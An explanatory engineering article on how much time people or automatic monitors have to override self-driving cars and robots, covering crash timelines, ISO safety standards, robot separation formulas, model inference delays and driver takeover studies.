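# How much time there is to override a robot or vehicle, and which responses are allowed: setting, stating and testing the limits

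## What an intervention window and a response envelope are

An override is an action by a person or a separate automatic function that replaces, limits or stops what a robot or vehicle's control system is doing. It protects people only if it comes early enough and causes no new harm. Engineers and regulators therefore specify an intervention window and a response envelope for a machine that steers itself. The intervention window is the time available for an override. The response envelope is the set of things an override may make the machine do, such as brake, steer, stop or hold still, with a limit on each.

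### A timeline from one crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. A Chevrolet ahead swerved right to avoid a Honda CR-V stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (about 120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found no record that either the Ford's driver or the system braked or steered before the impact. It determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the in-vehicle navigation system.

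The hazard began when the Honda came to rest in a live lane. Someone in the Ford could not have noticed it until the Chevrolet no longer blocked the view and the Honda was close enough to see in the dark. A witness who had been driving ahead of the Ford told NTSB that the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off, which would have delayed noticing it further.

Next on the timeline, the driver presses the brake or turns the wheel, or an automatic function commands braking or steering. The car takes time to respond because brake force has to build up and a heavy car cannot slow down or move across a lane instantly. The last event is the point after which no permitted braking or steering can keep the two cars apart. In San Antonio nobody acted, so the Ford passed that point while it was still some distance from the Honda.

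### The two terms and the condition that joins them

The intervention window runs from the moment a need to intervene can be noticed to the last moment at which an allowed response can still prevent the harm. It excludes any time the Honda stood out of sight, because the Ford's driver could not yet have noticed it. It also excludes the final moments before the impact, when the driver could only have reduced the damage.

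The response envelope covers more than stopping. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervention" only for a temporary change to an automated process that then continues, and distinguishes it from an emergency stop, which ends the process. His example is a car that parks itself. The driver may pause it while a group of small children walks past, take over for a while to keep the car off the soil around a tree, or let the car finish parking but make it change direction farther from the tree. An override in the wider sense includes all of these and the emergency stop, and each needs its own limits.

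Stopping is not always safe either. *The Importance of Time*, a note on industrial safety from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives standstill as the typical safe state for a spinning motor, "unless it's a flying airplane". A car that brakes to a halt in its motorway lane puts the driver behind it in the same position as the driver of the Ford.

The window and the envelope meet in one condition:

time needed + machine's response time < time to harm

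The time to harm starts when the need to intervene can be noticed. The time needed is how long the person or monitor takes to notice, decide and act. The machine's response time is how much of the time to harm the response uses up. For braking, this is the stopping distance divided by the original speed, because slowing down also delays the collision. The intervention window is the time to harm minus the machine's response time, and the condition holds when the time needed fits inside this window. The response also has to lie inside the envelope.

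Changing the envelope therefore changes the window. From the Ford's speed, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and about 186 metres if it brakes mildly, at 3. At that speed, the car covers the extra distance in about three and a half seconds, so a designer who permits only mild braking leaves that much less time to react. A claim that the driver has six seconds to act is incomplete unless it includes how hard the car may brake afterwards. A braking limit is also incomplete on its own, because it may protect passengers and following traffic but still leave too little time for anyone to react.

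*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) includes both a time limit and a limit on responses in its definition of "transferability". The term means a driverless vehicle's capability to pass control from its main driving function to a dedicated fallback, which the vehicle carries out by itself when it can no longer continue. The fallback has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, within a set time and without creating additional hazards for occupants or other road users. A quick stop in a dangerous place does not meet this definition, nor does a gentle manoeuvre that finishes too late.

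### Other names for the same ideas

"Intervention window" and "response envelope" are descriptive labels. Each industry has its own vocabulary for the timing, and the terms are not interchangeable.

| Term | Where engineers use it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerant time interval | Cars | Shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event |
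| Process safety time | Industrial plants | Time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing |
| Recovery delay | Autopilots | Time between the pilot's recognising a fault and starting to correct it |
| Response deadline | Ships | Latest time by which an operator must have responded |

The automotive definition comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) they still rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, which is where the interval ends.

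The plant definition is similarly ambiguous about when the period ends. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, ends it at the hazardous event. The wording that Analog Devices quotes from another part of the same standard, IEC 61508, ends it when the action to prevent that event must be complete. The second reading can give a shorter time, because pressure in a vessel may keep rising for a while after a valve closes.

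Both of these intervals start at the fault, even if nothing has revealed it yet. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, therefore separates process safety time from the shorter time left once a reading reaches the trip point, the value at which the safety system acts. That shorter time is much closer to an intervention window, because the full process safety time includes a period in which the operator may have had nothing to react to. An autopilot's recovery delay is part of the time needed, not the time available.

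### Three meanings of controllability

The word "controllability" is more confusing than any of these terms, because control engineers, car makers and writers of AI standards use it for different properties.

In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can bring it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. A linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with n state variables is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work and warn that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback, so it cannot be taken for granted when the context changes or nothing constrains what the machine may do. The rank test also puts no limit on the strength of the input, and with unlimited input a controllable linear system can reach its target in an arbitrarily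 short time. In a real car, tyre grip and the risk of injuring passengers limit the input, so passing the test does not determine the intervention window or the response envelope.

In ISO 26262, controllability is the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quoted this definition in a 2018 study of automated lane centring, and counts passengers and people near the vehicle among those persons. Shinde and colleagues give a narrower definition that mentions only the driver. The broader one matters in practice because a pedestrian may prevent the harm by stepping back from the kerb.

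Engineers sort each hazard into one of four controllability classes. They combine the class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises (exposure) to get an automotive safety integrity level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The last column gives the result for a hazard in the highest class for both severity and exposure.

| Class | Description | Resulting safety level |
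|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | D |

In an annex to the standard, quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 means that 90 per cent or more of drivers or other traffic participants are usually able to avoid harm. A hazard that fewer people can avoid belongs in C3. The definition uses a percentage because people differ in how much time they need, so the basic condition holds in only a share of cases.

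The class depends on which responses remain available. NHTSA gives the example of a car that begins to turn without driver input. If a brake fault causes the turn, engineers can assume that the driver can still steer, and the hazard may receive a lower safety level. If a steering fault causes it, the driver has lost the most useful response, and the level may be higher.

It depends just as much on the state of the driver. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), ISO 26262 assumes an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training. NHTSA's analysts doubted that drivers of partly automated cars always fit this description. They had found one study in which a disengaged driver steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which attention took on the order of 10 seconds to return to the road. They therefore rated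 partial automation separately for engaged and disengaged drivers. When the system steers too little and lets the car drift out of its lane, the hazard is rated level B with an engaged driver and level D with a disengaged one. The distracted driver in San Antonio is an example of a disengaged driver.

The scheme is hard to apply when nobody is expected to drive. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, and assigned them C3 throughout. This is cautious, but the class then no longer distinguishes a vehicle with a good fallback from one with none. Shinde and colleagues propose to restore the distinction with four classes of transferability, from T0 for a seamless, fully redundant fallback to T3 for one that is undefined or cannot be achieved. Manufacturers would have to declare the operating conditions, type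 of fault, traffic scene, manoeuvre and time limit behind each claim, and report a success rate with its confidence interval.

They also compare the class claimed at the design stage with the class the evidence supports. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle can reliably pull over onto the hard shoulder, which would be T1. Where the shoulder is blocked, the vehicle may only be able to stop in its lane, which could put it in T2. The manufacturer then has to qualify the claim, test further or keep the vehicle off such roads. The proposal has no official standing, and it leaves the acceptance thresholds to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and scenario.

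The newest of the three meanings comes from ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The specification defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller, who may be an authorised human or another external agent, to intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is in an "out of control state", which counts as unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

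The specification treats the transfer of control as separate from the control that follows. In a transfer, one party releases the control points, such as a switch or a software function, and another takes them over. A driver who has taken the wheel has completed the transfer but has not yet avoided a hazard. ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources used to perform it, including time, and its side effects on the surroundings. Uncertainty can arise on both sides during a transfer, for instance if the driver assumes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering.

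The specification is much less definite about timing than ISO 26262. In an early statement of purpose, ISO/IEC wrote that a transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. According to the introduction to the published text, a transfer "ideally" occurs within such limits. Neither sentence includes a figure, so a manufacturer still has to work out what is reasonable for a particular machine.

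### Control, oversight and who intervenes

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight. Control, in their usage, is operational and takes place before or during the machine's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works through policy and governance. The brake pedal in the Ford was a means of control, and the NTSB investigation two years later was oversight. Some arrangements combine them. An alarm may call a supervisor who then stops the machine, for example, but it prevents harm only because the supervisor has a working control. Intervention windows and response envelopes belong to control. Even excellent incident reviews do not ensure that someone can stop a machine in time.

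Manheim and Homewood concede that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line, for example, can count as part of the line or as a separate check on it. They are firmer about people whose only job is to approve what a machine has already decided. They regard this as an automated process with only the appearance of human oversight.

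Three kinds of controller can perform an override, and a machine may meet the basic condition with one kind but not another. A person on the spot, such as a driver or machine operator, sees the hazard directly and can often act on the machine by hand. Designers have to preserve that ability. NHTSA describes lane-centring systems whose steering torque may be limited to, for example, 3 newton-metres in either direction so that the driver can overpower them. This limit can also prevent the system from following sharper bends, which require more torque.

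A remote supervisor knows only what the sensors and the data link deliver, and sends every command back over the same link. ISO/IEC list communication interruption as a cause of an out-of-control state, so a machine that depends on remote supervision needs a fallback for when the link is down.

An automatic monitor is a separate function that watches the machine and triggers the override itself. It can work where people are too slow, as in the fuel-injection pumps that Manheim and Homewood mention, but only if engineers have defined in advance when its limits apply. It also has to detect the hazard, and a monitor that relies on the same sensors as the driving system may miss an unlit car that the driving system missed.

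## Calculating how much time there is to intervene

Engineers calculate an intervention window backwards, starting from the harm:

1. Name the harm precisely, such as the front of the car touching a stopped vehicle.
2. Find the last moment at which a response inside the envelope still avoids that harm.
3. Move this moment earlier by every delay between the decision to act and its physical effect. These delays come from computing, from communication and from the actuator, which is the brake, motor or valve that carries out the command.
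4. Find the moment at which someone or something can first notice the hazard, and leave out all the time before it.

What remains is the window. Noticing and deciding happen inside it, so engineers should not subtract time for them in step 3 as well.

### A car and a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that becomes visible at 150 metres. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/2a metres to stop. If D is the distance at which the obstacle becomes visible and t_d is the delay between the command and full braking, the window is

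W = D/v − v/2a − t_d

At its original speed, the car would reach the obstacle in six seconds. The table shows how much of that time is left for noticing and deciding under two braking limits. It leaves out t_d for now.

| Braking limit | Stopping distance | Distance left before braking | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 78 m | 72 m | 2.9 s |
| 7 m/s² | 45 m | 105 m | 4.2 s |

The gentler limit shortens the window by 1.3 seconds. If the electronics and brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the windows shrink to 2.6 and 3.9 seconds.

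Speed has a stronger effect because it both reduces the time to harm and lengthens the stopping distance. At 120 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 139 of its 150 metres to stop, and the window falls to about 0.3 seconds. An obstacle moving in the same direction as the car leaves more time. If the car is doing 25 m/s and a lorry 150 metres ahead is doing a steady 15 m/s, the car closes in at only 10 m/s. The same formula, with this closing speed as v, gives almost 14 seconds.

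A designer may want to give the driver ten seconds to take over and then allow only mild braking. The car covers 250 metres in ten seconds and needs another 78 to stop at 4 m/s², so the obstacle would have to be visible from about 328 metres. Few sensors or drivers can count on seeing that far at night or on a bend. A ten-second takeover period is therefore possible only if the machine keeps driving safely in the meantime, which includes braking for anything that appears. It suits events that the machine can foresee from far away, such as the end of the motorway it was designed for. Whether ten seconds is enough for the driver has to be judged separately, using data about people.

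### A robot arm and a person walking towards it

Engineers who work on industrial robots do a similar calculation in metres. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between a person and a robot, and the robot slows down or stops before the two get too close. The formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. As Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out, the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, has recently taken in that specification. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), which describes a robot cell in a motor factory, adds up the smallest permitted separation S term by term. With the last three terms combined into a single margin M, the sum is

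S = (t_r + t_s)·v_h + t_r·v_r + b + M

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (t_r + t_s)·v_h | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| t_r·v_r | How far the arm moves at full speed before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
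| b | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.2 m |
| M | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it, plus the uncertainty in the positions of robot and person | 0.3 m |
| S | Smallest permitted separation | 1.4 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance, so slowing the arm helps less than one might expect. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The person walks 0.64 metres of that during the stop alone.

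The walking speed is a fixed design value from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for the upper limbs. Someone running towards the arm moves faster than the walking value and may reach the arm before it stops.

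The separation also determines how much time there is to intervene. The gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so if the sensor first detects the person at 2.0 metres, the system must send the stop command within about a third of a second. The monitor uses 0.1 seconds of that. A colleague watching from a few metres away would have very little time to find and press a stop button.

Engineers can also turn the formula round and calculate the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance d:

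v_max = √(v_h² + (a·t_r)² + 2a(d − M)) − a·t_r − v_h

For a UR10e, a common industrial arm, Parma and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration (a) of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may move towards a person at about 1.4 m/s when it is 2 metres away and at just under 0.6 m/s when it is 1 metre away. At about half a metre, it must stand still.

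This caution greatly reduces production. In a 15,000-second simulation, a controller that used this formula completed only 41 laps of its task, because it assumed that the person would keep walking towards the arm at full speed. A controller that predicted the person's movement from measured acceleration completed 994 laps, but part of this gain came from its ability to swerve off its path, which the first controller lacked.

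The factory cell used fixed zones. The robot stopped if anything entered its workspace and slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed if something came close to the table. Its developers also built an extension that recalculates the separation every 0.1 seconds, so the protected zone grows and shrinks with the arm's speed. They estimate that this moving zone lengthens production time by 11 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the cell's own zones and 23 per cent for a fixed margin that stops the robot whenever anything enters it. The interval between calculations adds a delay that t_r has to include. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, a person and an arm come 26 centimetres closer in 0.1 seconds.

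### Adding up the delays

Engineers have to calculate reaction time and stopping time by adding up their parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* for a two-legged robot that stops when someone walks through a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of its work area.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
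| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link carries the stop command | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues estimate that the robot takes about 1.1 seconds to stop in the worst case. They allow 39 milliseconds for the radio link, but the link may be silent for up to 192 milliseconds before a watchdog timer makes the robot stop. Counting the full 192 milliseconds raises the total to about 1.27 seconds, and a walking person covers another 25 centimetres in the added time. Their own tests support the longer total. When they cut the connection 12 times, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stand still.

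Stopping takes by far the most time and is the least predictable step. A robot with both feet on the ground can halt quickly, but one in mid-step has to put its foot down first, so engineers need the stopping time from the worst point in the stride. If the robot is walking towards the light curtain, its speed also adds to the person's. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a calculation for mobile machines and people who may approach from any direction, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery*.

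### Faults inside the machine

The car and the arm both face a hazard outside the machine. When the hazard is a fault inside it, car makers work with the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out the condition that ISO 26262 places on it:

fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

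The detection time includes confirming that the fault is real. The reaction time lasts until the vehicle reaches a safe state, so it covers the whole manoeuvre, not just the command that starts it.

For example, a steering fault might accelerate a car sideways at 1 m/s² when the car is half a metre from the next lane, so that it crosses the line after one second. If the electronics take 0.2 seconds to detect and confirm the fault, 0.8 seconds remain to correct it. At 4 m/s², the car crosses the line in half a second, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the correction. The interval therefore depends on the fault, the speed and the space around the car, and engineers have to use the shortest one that can realistically occur.

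Manufacturers usually set a separate interval for each safety goal. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) does so for a car that switches to a backup system when its main one fails. The switching logic has to identify the system that still works, and every possible sequence of switching steps has to finish within the interval. The delay also depends on the layout of the electronics, because a function that runs across many small computers is delayed at each one. A single central computer is faster, but its failure can disable every function.

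### Delays in learned control models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each calculation, or inference, typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The model usually produces a batch of actions, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before it acts on newer images, so anything that happens after the camera took its picture cannot affect those actions.

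Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how these delays combine. In the best case, something happens just before the robot captures an image, and the robot responds after one inference. In the worst case, it happens just afterwards and the robot has to wait for the next image first. If the robot keeps moving while the model calculates, the longest reaction time is

inference time + time to carry out the committed actions

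If the robot pauses for each calculation, it takes one further inference time. The table applies this to π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, in a robot that performs 30 actions per second. Lu and colleagues measured the inference times on two graphics cards and published the average reaction times. The worst cases follow from their formula.

| Graphics card | During inference, the robot | Inference | Average reaction | Worst reaction |
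|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | keeps moving | 80 ms | 130 ms | 180 ms |
| RTX 4090 | pauses | 80 ms | 170 ms | 260 ms |
| RTX 4060 | keeps moving | 303 ms | 470 ms | 637 ms |
| RTX 4060 | pauses | 303 ms | 622 ms | 940 ms |

These figures already assume the smallest practical commitment, three actions on the faster card and ten on the slower one. If the arm in the earlier example relied on this model to notice the person, with the slower card and continuous movement, its reaction time would rise from 0.1 to 0.637 seconds and the separation would double from 1.4 to 2.8 metres. Using the average reaction time would give 2.4 metres, 43 centimetres too little in the worst case.

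Committing to more actions at once adds much more delay. A robot that carries out a chunk of 50 actions at 50 per second is committed for one second. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, argues that a robot can avoid this by calculating the next chunk while it moves, and that the time for one calculation, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds, then limits its reaction time. According to Lu and colleagues' analysis, this is only the best case. Even if each calculation starts as soon as the previous one ends, an event that happens just after an image is taken needs about twice the time of one calculation to affect the robot.

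*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a study of game-playing software, describes the same problem in terms very close to an intervention window. It defines v_e as the moment an event first becomes visible and d_e as the latest moment at which a corrective action can begin. If the software requests new actions every T seconds and always has P seconds of older actions left to carry out at that point, it is certain to respond in time only if

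T + P ≤ d_e − v_e

P cannot be shorter than the inference time, because the software would run out of actions while it waited for new ones.

Published inference times are a poor substitute for timing the actual robot. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) uses an inference time of 150 milliseconds for the same π0.5 model, and reports that a technique for joining chunks smoothly makes each inference 1.79 times as long, or nearly 270 milliseconds. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) runs its model on a separate server, and its published speeds leave out the 10 to 15 milliseconds that communication with the robot typically takes.

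Committing to fewer actions at a time does not always help. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick cubes off a conveyor belt and varied how many actions it carried out from each chunk. An early version of their model did best with 5 actions, and a version with more training did best with 15. The more trained version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when it replanned often, it kept starting over and made little progress. Faster inference alone did not help much either, because the robot lost time whenever a new chunk failed to join up with the old one.

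Li and colleagues ran only 15 to 20 trials per setting and measured successful picks, not stopping times, so their results do not provide a figure for the time available to intervene. They recommend that developers report how old the observation behind each action is, which an engineer needs for a delay budget.

A stop command can bypass the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends local force and collision protection that is independent of the model and that the model cannot directly override. A stop button that cuts off the remaining actions also avoids the model's delay. If a person tells the robot to stop in words that the model must interpret, they have to wait for the next inference and for the robot to finish any actions already committed.

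### Common errors in the calculation

The calculation should use the worst-case delay rather than the published average. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), for instance, gives the expected reaction time of the robot model OpenVLA as 160 milliseconds plus half a control step, but an event may have to wait a whole step, depending on when it occurs. Lu and colleagues treat the inference time as constant, so even the worst case from their formula is too low if the network or processor sometimes runs slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore asks developers to examine the slowest responses and missed deadlines along the whole path from sensor to actuator.

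Using an average speed can cause a similar error. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses half the arm's maximum speed in its separation calculation, to allow for the arm slowing down as it stops. This is reasonable for the braking distance, but the arm has not begun to brake during the reaction time, so halving its speed for that period makes the calculated separation too short.

Another error is to start counting the time at the alarm. In the car example, the obstacle becomes visible at 150 metres. If the system takes one second to recognise it and warn the driver, the car is 125 metres away when the warning sounds. The driver then has 1.9 seconds, not 2.9, before braking at 4 m/s² must begin. For internal faults, *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) avoids this error by recording when the fault occurs separately from when the system detects it.

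Robot calculations often leave out detection time in the same way. In an example with a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of only 0.236 metres, before adding margins for the sensor. The example's reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers just two cycles of the robot's controller. If a camera system took 100 milliseconds to detect the person, the separation would grow by another 0.66 metres. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) explicitly counts this delay, including any processing on remote servers.

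The UR10e example also combines a stopping time of 100 milliseconds with a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, but an arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s over 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres. Engineers should take both values from the same measured stop.

Finally, many calculations treat friction and load as constant. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) states that its simplified separation formula depends on constant deceleration. A heavier tool or workpiece can change that deceleration from one job to the next. If a load halves the deceleration of the arm in the worked example, the arm takes 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop, and the separation rises from 1.4 to 2.2 metres.

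Snow may limit braking to 2 m/s². The car in the example then needs 156 metres to stop from 90 km/h, so it hits an obstacle that becomes visible at 150 metres even if it starts braking immediately. To restore the 2.9-second window, it would have to slow to about 70 km/h before the obstacle came into view.

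## How long a person on the spot needs to take over

In the car example, the driver had 2.9 seconds to notice a stationary obstacle, decide what to do and start braking. Whether that is enough depends on the driver and on what they were doing beforehand. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with car drivers.

The driver's task depends on the car's level of automation on a widely used scale from the engineering body SAE International. BlueCruise, the partial automation system in the San Antonio crash, is level 2, where the driver has to watch the road. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control.

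### The steps of a takeover

| Step | What the driver does | What can slow or spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears, feels or sees a warning, or sees the hazard itself | A warning that appears only on a display |
| Looking | Turns to the road and the mirrors | A task that needs the eyes |
| Understanding | Works out what is wrong and where other vehicles are | Dense traffic, or a belief that the car will cope |
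| Deciding | Chooses to brake, steer or do neither | Several possible responses |
| Reaching the controls | Puts hands and feet in place | A phone or tablet in the hand |
| Acting well | Brakes or steers enough, without creating a new danger | Too little time left |

The steps overlap, and drivers do not always follow this order. In simulators, they typically look up within about a second of a request and touch the wheel within two seconds. At that point, they may still be working out what the request is about.

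A driver with both hands on the wheel has not necessarily regained control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. The review does not use the return of the hands as the end point, since earlier experiments had shown that drivers take about as long to get ready physically in one situation as in another, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

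*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) provides stronger evidence from test-track experiments. Drivers supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as the Chevrolet revealed the Honda in San Antonio. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

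In a Volvo Cars presentation, *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, Ljung Aust (2020) compared trust in the car between drivers who crashed and drivers who did not. Only drivers with high trust crashed. They had noticed the object and looked at it, but apparently expected the car to deal with it, so their takeover failed at the understanding step. Signs of this may appear earlier. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) links three patterns of behaviour before the object appeared to later crashes, and uses them in an algorithm to predict which drivers will crash.

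The takeover continues after the first input, until the driver is controlling the car well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tracked drivers' eyes and the car's movements in a simulator. Their measurements suggested that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control properly, several times as long as most studies report for the first input.

### How a shorter warning affects the response

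Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. As the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing an accident in the lane, the car signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before reaching the accident, and half had 7. A smaller group drove the same route manually.

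The analysis covers 15 drivers with the shorter warning and 13 with the longer one. It excludes four others who had noticed the accident early. The distances and the braking in the table follow from the speed and the average times.

| | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first deliberate input | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Time left after that | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Distance left at 120 km/h | 97 m | 137 m |
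| Constant braking needed to stop in that distance | 5.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally less well. More of them braked, although steering into the empty middle lane would have been enough, and three made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with the longer warning took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them 1.2 of the two extra seconds for the manoeuvre.

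The experiment gives only weak support for the claim that a shorter warning makes the manoeuvre more violent, because the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was significant, and even with 7 seconds' warning, drivers who had been distracted accelerated, braked or swerved about three times as hard as the attentive manual drivers. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision. Seven seconds was therefore enough for these drivers to act, but not for all of them to check that the manoeuvre was safe.

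The participants were also young, with an average age of under 28, and worked for a car maker. Other drivers may respond differently.

### Unhurried takeovers

A driver who is about to leave the motorway does not have to react as quickly as possible. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this kind of planned takeover in a simulator. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and took over when the car asked them to, with no hazard or deadline.

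According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph (about 113 km/h). Those who had been reading were slower and varied more. The range was this wide even though requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave drivers more reason to expect one than they would have had after an hour without any.

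Experiments measure the time drivers take, which equals the time they need only when they are trying to be quick. A driver with no deadline may finish a paragraph, put the newspaper away and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so the longest time, 25.7 seconds, may be more than that driver needed. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, report that drivers without time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what they were doing.

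Eriksson and Stanton object to using results from emergencies to plan ordinary handovers. If drivers always have only seven seconds to take over, they may rush, swerve or brake harshly. Those responses may be acceptable when they prevent a crash, but on an open road they endanger other people for no benefit.

### What changes the takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times in the 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The drivers who averaged 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown.

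The pooled studies also show how much individual conditions matter. For each row of the table, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, so the differences are not due to different laboratories testing different drivers.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
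| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies and are less certain. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when it is not urgent, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

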